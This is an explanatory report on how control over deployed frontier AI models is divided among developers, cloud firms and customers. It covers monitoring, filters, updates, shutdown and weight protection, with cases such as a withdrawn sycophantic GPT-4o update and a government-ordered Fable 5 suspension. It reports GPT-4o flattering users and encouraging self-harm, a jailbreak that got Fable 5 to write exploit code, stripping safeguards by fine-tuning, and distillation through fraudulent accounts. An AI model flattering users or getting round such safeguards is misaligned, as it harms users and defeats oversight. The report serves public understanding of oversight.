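# Hosted and on-premises deployment of frontier AI models: who controls a deployed copy

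## What does it mean to control a deployed copy of a model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Its developer is the company that trained it. Deploying the model means running a copy of it for users. A popular model runs as many identical copies at once, on machines that may be in different countries and belong to different companies. A copy's operator is whoever runs the machines it is on, which can be the developer, a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), or the customer.

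Most customers have used frontier models by sending requests to remote servers. Claude ran only on servers of Anthropic or its cloud partners until December 2026, when AWS and Anthropic announced a version for customers' own data centres, according to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). Google was already offering Gemini for customers' premises in 2025, and other developers publish models that anyone can download. The same model can run in all these places, but where it runs affects who can monitor the copy, alter it, switch it off or take it elsewhere.

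### Weights, inference and serving software

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model gives good answers. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, described weights in SecurityWeek as "just a very, very long series of numbers", sometimes trillions of them, that contain everything the model has learned from its data.

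Running the finished model is called inference. The machine turns a request into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long chain of multiplications, turns the result into a small piece of text, and repeats. Inference reads the weights without changing them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, notes that a server can therefore keep one fixed set of weights in its chips' memory and answer millions of requests with it. This process doesn't require the developer, so a copy will keep working whether or not the company that trained it approves or still exists.

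The serving software around the weights receives requests, applies filters, keeps logs and returns answers. Some of a model's safeguards are in the weights, because training taught the model to refuse certain requests. The filters and logs are in the serving software, so whoever controls that software decides whether they run. Serving software is easy to get. The software company GitLab (2026) recommends one such program, vLLM, to customers who run open models on their own machines. Someone with the weights of an unpublished model would also need the code that specifies how the weights fit together, but that code is small compared with the weights.

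Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, but duplicating one only requires copying a file. RAND's earlier work on weight security, covered in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, noted that a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Weights are still easier to protect than a developer's know-how, because a company can gather them on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with this know-how, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

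### How big is a copy?

The memory that weights take up is their number times the space for each one. Engineers can store a weight with more or fewer binary digits (bits), trading some accuracy for size, and eight bits make a byte. So a model with N weights at b bits each needs N × b / 8 bytes. For one trillion weights at 8 bits, that is 10^12 × 8 / 8 = 10^12 bytes, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). At 16 bits the same model needs 2,000 GB. (The trillion is a round number for the sake of the arithmetic, not the size of any named model.)

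The weights have to be in the AI chips' memory for the model to answer quickly. NVIDIA's DGX B200 server has eight chips with 180 GB each, or 1,440 GB in total. The 8-bit version of the example model fits with 440 GB to spare, but the 16-bit version would need a second server.

This limit depends on the generation of chip and is higher on newer servers. NVIDIA's documentation for the DGX B300 lists eight chips of 288 GB each, for a total of about 2,300 GB, although an NVIDIA product page gives 2,100 GB for the same machine. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* lists 2,300 GB for the newest model. The 16-bit version just fits on these servers, with between 100 and 300 GB left over. That is tight, because the same memory must also hold intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and these grow with the length and number of conversations.

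A B200 server is about 44 cm high and 90 cm long, and draws at most around 14 kilowatts. One of its eight data drives could hold three copies of the model's 8-bit weights. A public service needs far more servers, since each can answer only a limited number of requests at once. A thief, or a company that wants the model only for its own staff, may not need so many.

### Six powers over a copy

"Control" lumps together several abilities that can come apart. It helps to separate six of them:

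- seeing what the model is used for, by reading requests and answers or records of them;
- blocking uses, by turning away particular requests or kinds of request;
- updating the copy, by installing newer weights or newer serving software;
- retraining it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data;
- stopping it, for one customer or for everyone;
- preventing copying, so that nobody can take the weights and run them elsewhere.

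A power in this sense is something a party can actually do with the systems that run the model, not a right under a contract. A usage policy (the contract terms that forbid certain uses) may entitle the developer to complain about a forbidden use, but the developer still has to find out about it.

A developer that hosts its own model gets most of these powers because every request passes through its servers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list the controls a developer loses when the weights are public. Users can easily disable filters outside the model. Nobody can monitor use centrally or check who the customers are. Anyone can retrain the model, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to remove their safeguards.

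Two OpenAI models show how hosting affects a developer's power to stop a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which has had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could take down the download page, but the copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

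The power to stop a copy differs from most of the other powers because whoever controls the electricity always has it. It is more important to ask who else can stop the copy, and especially whether anyone can do so against the operator's wishes.

Preventing copying matters because the developer's other forms of control depend on it. Suppose a developer can monitor, filter, update and switch off a copy in a customer's building, but the customer can read the weights off the machine. The customer can then start a second copy with no logs or filters, retrain it, and keep it after the contract ends. The developer still controls the first copy, but that no longer restricts what the customer can do with the model. Preventing copying doesn't depend on the other forms of control in the same way, since a machine can keep its weights secure even if the developer can't see what users ask the model.

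It is hard to judge how well developers currently hold this power. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but an undetected theft would leave no public record. The report also warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

### From the developer's servers to the customer's device

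The *International AI Safety Report* sorts models by what users may do with them, on a seven-step scale of access from fully closed to fully open. The scale goes directly from hosted models that customers can fine-tune to weights that anyone can download, which leaves out several commercial arrangements in between. Sorting by distance from the developer, based on where the machine is and who runs it, distinguishes these arrangements.

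When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer holds all six powers, except for what it gives up by contract. Anthropic, for example, offers business customers "zero data retention" on request, which limits the records it can consult later.

Developers also deploy models on a partner's cloud, and they rent much of their computing from companies such as AWS, Microsoft and Google. *CloakLM* describes the basic division, in which the developer keeps control of the software and gives up physical control of the hardware. But a cloud company can also run the software. AWS customers can get the same Claude models with either the developer or AWS running the software, which shows that powers over a model can be split.

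In the first version, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes, AWS handles only login and billing. Anthropic operates the service, processes the prompts and answers, sets each customer's usage limits, and typically adds new features on the day they come out. Requests may leave AWS for another cloud. In the second version, Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the service, processes the prompts and answers, sets the usage limits, and adds new features on its own schedule. AWS's *Data protection* explains that after the developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter.

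A developer often sees nothing of what happens on Bedrock, but this depends on the model. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which Bedrock keeps prompts and answers and shares them with the developer, and some models are available only to customers who turn it on. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* objects that one command changes the setting for a whole account, after which Anthropic receives the prompts and outputs for the models concerned and holds them for 30 days. Another company can therefore gain access to this data without any change to the weights, the machines or the operator.

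In a managed on-premises deployment, the machines are in the customer's building, but the cloud company still runs them. With AI Factories, the product behind the December announcement, the customer supplies space and electricity, and AWS installs and operates everything else. Prompts and automatic safety checks stay on site, while management and updates go through an off-site AWS region, according to HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始*.

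With a sealed appliance, the customer also owns the machine. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes one version of Gemini for which the customer buys and maintains Google-certified hardware, while Google supplies and manages the software. The seal is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data and programs encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read them. It usually comes with attestation, a signed report from the chip that proves which hardware and software it is running. Confidential computing is also useful in an ordinary cloud, where an administrator with full privileges could otherwise pull prompts or weights out of memory, as *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) notes. The paper adds that large models easily outgrow the protected memory in earlier designs, and that moving encrypted data around slows the system down.

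An appliance can be connected to outside networks or air-gapped, with no link to them. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a product that the customer hosts, controls and manages. The developer can't update an air-gapped appliance over its own network, so a new version has to be delivered another way.

A customer-held copy under licence is not sealed, so the customer can read the weights and the developer relies on the contract. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a technical substitute for the contract, in which the developer distributes a deliberately degraded model and a secret key, made of a small part of the weights, that restores it. This protects against someone who steals the file without the key, but a customer that has both has a working model, so the developer still relies on the contract.

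Open weights are the same thing without a particular customer. The developer may attach a licence, but it doesn't know who has the model.

The last arrangement is the embedded model, which runs inside a device such as a robot, a car or a phone. It fits the ordering least well because the user has the device, far from the developer, but the manufacturer may still keep firm control of it through locked hardware and over-the-air updates (software changes sent over a network). The manufacturer is often not the company that trained the model.

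The table lists the party that can usually exercise each power. "Varies" means that the answer commonly depends on the contract, the product or a setting.

| Arrangement | See use | Block uses | Update | Retrain | Stop | Prevent copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own servers | Developer (varies) | Developer | Developer | Developer; customer through a fine-tuning service (varies) | Developer | Developer |
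| Partner's cloud | Cloud company or developer (varies) | Cloud company or developer (varies) | Developer supplies, operator installs | Developer; customer through a fine-tuning service (varies) | Cloud company or developer (varies) | Cloud company and developer together |
| Managed on-premises | Customer; others (varies) | Cloud company, with checks on site (varies) | Cloud company | Developer; customer through a fine-tuning service (varies) | Customer or cloud company | Cloud company |
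| Sealed appliance | Customer | Customer, plus filters in the supplied software (varies) | Supplier if connected, customer if air-gapped | Supplier (varies) | Customer; supplier if connected (varies) | Supplier, through encryption |
| Customer-held copy under licence | Customer | Customer | Customer, if the developer supplies new versions (varies) | Customer; licence may forbid it (varies) | Customer | Customer |
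| Open weights | Each holder | Each holder | Each holder | Each holder | Each holder, for its own copy | Nobody |
| Embedded model | Device maker (varies) | Device maker | Device maker (varies) | Device maker | Owner; device maker (varies) | Device maker (varies) |

The columns show that the developer loses its powers at different stages. In a partner's cloud, the developer may not be able to see the requests, but the weights are still fairly safe. It can sometimes still protect the weights from copying on the customer's own premises, but not once the customer can read them.

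### Why customers want a copy nearby

Companies most readily cite rules about data as their reason for wanting a local copy. Infobae reported that Gökhan Gökçay, an executive at the Turkish bank Akbank, told AWS that banks in Turkey must keep their systems and data inside the country. A hosted service with servers in Turkey could satisfy such a rule. But Claude Platform on AWS lets customers choose only between the United States, at a 10% higher price, and anywhere in the world, so this bank would need a local copy to comply.

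Secrecy is a separate motive, since it concerns who can read the data, not which country it is in. Forlex, a Brazilian company that makes software for lawyers, says many law firms must keep client data in their own data centres because of professional confidentiality. Rules forbid some of GitLab's customers from sending source code to any outside service.

Control also includes being able to keep using the model. A customer can lose access to a hosted model if the provider changes its policy. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on "sovereign" AI, gives this dependence as one reason for organisations to hold their own models. It also argues that holding the weights may not be enough, because an organisation that downloads another developer's model still depends on that developer's training choices, and tests can't establish that the weights contain no hidden backdoor.

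A local model avoids the delay of sending data over a network. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) counts this among the advantages of local models, along with control over updates. The time saved can be decisive for a machine in motion, though it probably matters little for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer.

Sources disagree on whether cost favors on-premises deployment. TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* lists cost and data sovereignty among the reasons companies set up AI on their own premises. Gates (2026), in *Running on-premise in an agentic world*, calls the same practice costly, slow and quickly outdated. Both could be right about different customers. An owned server costs much the same whether it is busy or idle, while a hosted service usually charges by use, so which is cheaper depends largely on how steadily the customer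 uses the server. Petrobras, the Brazilian state oil company, was still weighing the economics of AI Factories when AWS named it as an interested customer.

Customers that insist on holding the weights usually also have to use less capable models. GitLab wrote in May 2026 that the strongest models tend to appear in the cloud first, and that open models were the only workable choice for teams with no outside connection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by "several months", while the paper by Casper and colleagues estimates 6 to 12 months. Managed on-premises products are meant to close that gap by running the closed model at the customer's site, on the condition that the customer can never read the weights.

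## What can a developer do to a model it hosts?

To see what a developer can do to a model on its own servers, suppose a programmer asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to find the security flaws in some code.

### The path of a request

The service first checks the account by reading a login, or a secret key that identifies a business customer's program, and looking up what the customer may use. The developer can suspend the account or lower its usage limits at this step. But it can only distinguish customers by what it knows about them. For example, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

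Next, an input filter checks the request. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous ones like the programmer's, since an attacker and a defender would both want to know where the flaws are. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic can make the classifiers stricter without the customer's agreement, though it invites users to report requests blocked by mistake.

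The service then adds system instructions, which is text that comes before the user's request and tells the model how to behave. In a chat app, the developer writes this text and can change it overnight. Businesses that build products on a hosted model usually write their own system instructions.

The model then reads the instructions and the request and writes an answer. The developer decides which weights are used. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before releasing an update to everyone, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old version.

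An output filter checks the model's answer before the customer receives it, because a request that looks harmless can still produce a harmful answer. The developer can see the answer and stop it at this stage, but nobody can take it back once the customer has it.

The service may then log the request and the answer. Business customers can often get an agreement that the developer will store nothing, but not always for the strongest models. Anthropic classes some of these as Covered Models, which have extra rules for data retention, safety review and access wherever customers use them, as AWS (2026) explained when it began offering Fable 5.1. A business that normally has zero retention must turn retention on for the part of its account that uses such a model. The developer needs the customer's consent to keep the data, but a customer that refuses can't use the model.

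The last step is later review by software or people, which can reveal patterns that no single request shows, such as an attack split into fifty innocent-looking questions. Anthropic says it keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around its safeguards. Developers can also train models on records of use. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with bad results.

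### How OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o

That version was the flattering GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI watched users' reactions over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced the problem but left the new weights in place. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version by Tuesday morning and paying users were due to get it later that day,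 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI could change the model's instructions overnight and replace its weights in about a day, for hundreds of millions of people who didn't have to install anything. The same control had let it give all of them a faulty model. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery. It went ahead because its automatic tests looked good and the users in the small trial liked the new version.

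### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also use a developer's control. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

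Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received a US export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

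The directive didn't apply to US citizens, but they lost access too because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from other users with its account checks. Anthropic also asked AWS to cut off both models for all users in all regions. AWS announced this at 9:26 pm, about four hours after the letter arrived, in a notice copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

Customers could do little except use a different model. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. The State of AI, a news site, reported that sessions in progress failed, that new requests went to a weaker model, and that no business contract gave an exemption. Subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and 14 and cancelled by June 20 could apparently get partial refunds, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which cited *Forbes*. Customers couldn't run their own copy because they had never had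 the weights. *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, an opinion piece in Mint, complained that Indian institutions had their work stopped by order of a government they don't answer to.

The dispute was about how dangerous Fable 5 was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code that exploited the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described this as making a cyber weapon operable. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

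Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. Every other model it tested, including several older and weaker Claude models, could write the same exploit code. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also wrote an open letter arguing that Fable 5 wasn't uniquely dangerous. Anthropic seems to have the stronger case on the flaws in Amazon's report, but that doesn't settle whether the same method could have produced something worse. The government never publicly described a specific threat.

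The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on its general export regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. He calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Those regulations fit weights best, since weights are technology that someone could send abroad. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers while people in other countries use it, so a rule about exporting weights wouldn't affect ordinary users. The letter instead put a licence requirement on the two models themselves, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. It is doubtful that using a model from abroad counts as exporting it. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many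 lawmakers thought the existing rules didn't cover it.

Anthropic objected but complied, and negotiated. On June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock the same day.

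The pressure affected what the model would answer as well as whether it was available. The service returned with a new classifier, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to the letter that lifted the controls, Anthropic had also agreed to actively look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Baran (2026) reported that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

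The government did all this by writing to one company, which could stop every copy that customers were using. A similar letter to OpenAI about gpt-oss-120b would not have affected the copies people had already downloaded.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that such requests are voluntary in name only after what happened to Anthropic. The president's executive order of June 2 had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The government finished a framework for reviewing new models in August but didn't publish it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions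 About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). Customers therefore can't easily predict when a hosted model might disappear again.

### When a partner's cloud hosts the model

Anthropic had to ask AWS to withdraw the models from Bedrock because AWS operates that service. Customers can also use Claude through the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. The table shows who does what in each arrangement.

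| | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS | OpenAI models on Azure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the copy | AWS | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Can see stored prompts | AWS, for some models | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Checks for misuse | AWS | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Can cut off a customer | AWS | Anthropic; AWS through the login | Microsoft |
| Can withdraw a model | AWS, including at Anthropic's request | Anthropic | Microsoft |

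Customers log in to Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS through AWS and get one AWS bill for both. But on the Claude Platform, their data leaves what AWS calls its boundary, the systems that AWS secures and controls. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* recommends Bedrock to companies that need to keep their data inside that boundary.

That advice did not help with Fable 5 at first. When the model came out in June, Bedrock customers could use it only if they turned on data sharing with Anthropic, which included human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed with AWS. AWS warned customers who accepted the new terms that their data would leave its boundary.

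By November AWS had changed the arrangement. AWS itself now stores the prompts and answers for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review them. It sends nothing to Anthropic, even for customers who still have the old sharing setting. Most other models on Bedrock need no human review. If a customer forbids storage, Bedrock rejects that customer's requests to the three Fable models.

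After this change, Anthropic can no longer see the prompts, but it can still set conditions. AWS reviews the data because Anthropic won't supply the models otherwise, and it consults Anthropic when a customer asks for an exemption. Eligible companies can get an exemption through the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, which AWS and Anthropic built so that customers could use Covered Models while keeping the data in a cloud environment they control.

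AWS also runs its own classifiers on Bedrock traffic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may share statistics from them with the developer, so Anthropic could learn that a certain kind of misuse is growing without seeing an example of it. How much AWS stores depends on the developer. AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only what the classifiers flag.

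Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI is older and works much like Bedrock. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for the Azure service, the copy runs in Microsoft's own environment and doesn't connect to OpenAI's services. Microsoft therefore has the weights on its machines, and OpenAI can't see the prompts or answers. Microsoft filters both, and it may keep prompts for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Its staff can review suspicious prompts unless the customer has an exemption. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it normally gives the customer a chance to fix the problem before suspending access.

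A ban from one service may not apply on another. Someone whom OpenAI has banned from ChatGPT could, in principle, use the same model through an employer's Azure account, where Microsoft decides who has access and may not know about the ban. Each partner that hosts the model also adds machines from which a thief could steal the weights, and employees who might make a mistake or be bribed.

### What hosting can't prevent

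If someone stole the weights, the developer would lose most of the control that hosting provides. It couldn't withdraw the stolen copy as OpenAI withdrew its update, and a government order to the developer wouldn't stop the thief from running that copy. Hosting protects against theft only as far as the servers are secure.

Imitation is a more ordinary problem because it needs only the answers that the service already sells. Someone sends a hosted model many questions, records its answers, and trains another model on the pairs. AI researchers call this distillation. In 2023 a Stanford team made Alpaca by training an open model from Meta on 52,000 examples, generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500.

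How much an imitator gains this way is disputed. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested several imitation models later in 2023 and found that they had picked up the original's confident style, but little of its ability on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. This finding probably applies more to small, cheap efforts than to large ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A developer can ban such accounts when it finds them, but it can't take back the answers they have collected or switch off a model that someone else has trained on them.

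Monitoring also misses some harmful requests, even when the developer sees every request. Part of the difficulty is that harmful requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 in every million requests are harmful, and that a filter blocks 99% of those but also 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 harmful ones, let one through, and block 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. Any filter for something rare has this problem. A less strict filter would block fewer harmless requests but let more harmful ones through.

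Anthropic chose safeguards for Fable 5 that blocked many harmless requests, and many users complained that they were too broad. Amazon's researchers still found the gap in the filter within days. Anthropic doesn't think any developer can currently close all such gaps, and it expects someone to eventually find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The later steps therefore matter more, because a developer that keeps logs can notice an attack that got past the filter and block the next one. The developer doesn't have those logs for customers with zero retention, so an attack that the filter misses may leave no record to investigate.

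## Can a model run in the customer's building and stay under the developer's control?

On December 2, 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that customers can run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. AWS launched AI Factories a year earlier, and Amazon compared them to a private AWS Region (a Region is a group of data centres serving one area). OpenAI's models are also coming to AI Factories, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Their availability depends on geography, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos*.

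An AI Factory customer wants to keep its data on its own premises, and the developer wants to be sure the customer can't copy the weights.

### Who supplies and runs an AI Factory

Accounts differ on who supplies the hardware. Wheatley (2026) wrote in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that companies provide "the physical data center hardware" and AWS runs it for them. But according to AWS's product page, the customer provides only a data centre and power, and AWS brings the networking, storage and AI chips, which are either its own Trainium chips or NVIDIA's.

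AWS needs about three to six months to set up a factory once the site is ready, according to its FAQ. Only AWS staff may operate the equipment, though a customer can ask for local staff with a particular nationality or security clearance. The customer decides which accounts may use the factory and can share the machines with a group it trusts, such as other government agencies. It doesn't have to negotiate a separate agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI, because their models come with Bedrock.

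It isn't clear whether any customer is using Claude this way yet. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) names Akbank, Forlex and Petrobras as organisations "looking to" bring Claude onto their premises, but Wheatley describes Akbank as already using it for customer support and risk management. Amazon's wording is probably more reliable, since the service was new that day and Amazon had good reason to advertise a working customer. Infobae quotes Petrobras as only "exploring" AI Factories.

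In the largest known project, AWS is building a site with up to 150,000 AI chips for Humain, a Saudi company. The project dates from the 2025 launch, before Claude was available, and Humain didn't mention Claude in its statement.

### The path of a prompt and the path of a command

An employee's prompt can travel to the factory over a private connection inside the same facility, without crossing the public internet. The model runs there, and the answer comes back the same way. The data stays inside the factory unless the customer connects it to a service in an AWS Region, such as Amazon's S3 storage.

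However, administrators manage the factory through a linked parent Region, using that Region's ordinary console and network addresses. The factory appears in their accounts next to AWS's own data centres.

This separation is common in cloud computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on running models without exposing weights or prompts, calls the two parts the data plane and the control plane. The control plane is the set of administrative tools for shutting down, duplicating or reconfiguring a service. A cloud company can bar its staff from the data plane and still let them use the control plane. AWS says its staff can't log in to the host machines or read their memory. That protects a bank's prompts, but it doesn't prevent AWS from turning off the bank's model.

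This matters to customers who want a local copy because they fear losing access. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, and AWS turned the model off on Bedrock within hours. AWS also operates the AI Factories, so the government could presumably have a model turned off at an AI Factory in Istanbul too. Akbank told AWS that it wanted "sovereign infrastructure". An AI Factory would keep the bank's data in Turkey, but an American company would still run the machines.

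A customer might try to keep the model by cutting the management link. The FAQ doesn't specify how long a factory would keep running without its parent Region, so an outsider can't tell whether this would work.

### Where do the misuse filters run?

AWS promises "zero operator access" for AI Factories. For Mantle, the software that runs models on Bedrock, this means that nobody working for AWS, the customer or the developer can read the prompts, according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that all Bedrock models use Mantle.

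A misuse filter can still work under that rule because it is software. It can read a prompt in the same protected memory as the model, block it, and store nothing. In June 2026 AWS described Bedrock's misuse detection as fully automatic, with no human review.

Human review is harder to reconcile with AI Factories, whose purpose is to keep prompts in the customer's building. AWS treats its review of stored Fable traffic on Bedrock as an exception to zero operator access. Fable is also offered in AI Factories, at least in some regions. If the same rule applied there, AWS would have to either store the prompts on site and give its reviewers access, or send the prompts to an AWS Region.

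AWS hasn't made its solution public. Its page on misuse detection doesn't mention AI Factories. According to the HeadTopics report on the launch, the automatic safety checks run on site, but the report doesn't cover stored prompts or human reviewers. It also isn't public whether Anthropic receives misuse statistics from the factories.

Customers in the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme are exempt from traffic storage until December 31, 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them keep the traffic in their own storage, encrypted with their own keys, while automatic checks run on it. An AI Factory could work the same way, but the documentation doesn't connect the programme to AI Factories.

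### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google offered a leading closed model on customers' premises well before AWS did. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced the plan in April 2025. By August, the air-gapped version was generally available and the connected version was in preview, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Early adopters included three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI.

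Google supplies the hardware for the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, while customers of the connected version buy their own (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). The US government has authorised the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret work.

According to Google Cloud's technical documentation for the connected version, the customer buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, in the exact configuration Google has certified, and sends Google the machine's identification numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software. The machine needs a constant internet connection, and a repeated exchange called a "heartbeat" lets Google check its state. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the part of the machine that runs the model shuts down until contact resumes.

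So Google can stop a connected copy even though the customer owns the server. But a long internet outage also stops the copy, so the customer can lose the use of a model running on its own premises.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and relatively light model from 2025, is the only model the documentation lists for this setup. In April 2026 Sambi announced a preview of newer Flash models on newer NVIDIA chips. An on-premises product may not include everything the developer sells in its cloud.

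Google leaves much of the governing of use to the customer. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the product comes with safety tools that companies can use to detect harmful content and enforce their policies. A newer component, the AI gateway, can log every request to a model. A bank, for example, can use these tools to supervise its employees, but they don't let Google see what the bank itself is doing.

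### The Cirrascale appliance

In April 2026 Cirrascale, a small American cloud company, began offering Gemini on a single server that can run without any outside connection. The server is a Google-certified Dell machine with eight NVIDIA chips. Customers can put it in their own building or in a Cirrascale data centre, according to Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026). The hardware belongs to Cirrascale or the customer, not to Google.

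Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the appliance holds the model's weights only in memory that needs power, so unplugging the machine erases them (*Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026). He also said that if anyone tampers with the machine's protections, it turns off, records the violation, and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google before anyone can use it again.

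Cirrascale's (2026) press release, published the same day, confirms that Gemini can run connected or air-gapped, but it doesn't mention vanishing weights. An air-gapped machine that loses its only copy in a power cut can't download another, and Driggers didn't explain in the interview how it would recover. Perhaps an encrypted copy stays on the disks and only the readable version disappears, or perhaps somebody has to bring the model back.

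A customer can load a new version of the model by briefly connecting the appliance to Google over a private line. If the customer can never allow that connection, Cirrascale wipes the old server and replaces it with one that has the new version.

| | AWS AI Factory | Gemini, connected | Gemini, air-gapped | Cirrascale appliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplies the hardware | AWS | Customer, to Google's specification | Google | Cirrascale or customer |
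| Link to the supplier | To the parent AWS Region | Constant | None | Only for updates, or none |
| If the link fails | Not public | Model stops after 30 minutes | Doesn't apply | Keeps running, if air-gapped |
| Protection of weights | AWS's Nitro hardware | Confidential computing | Details not public | Confidential computing |

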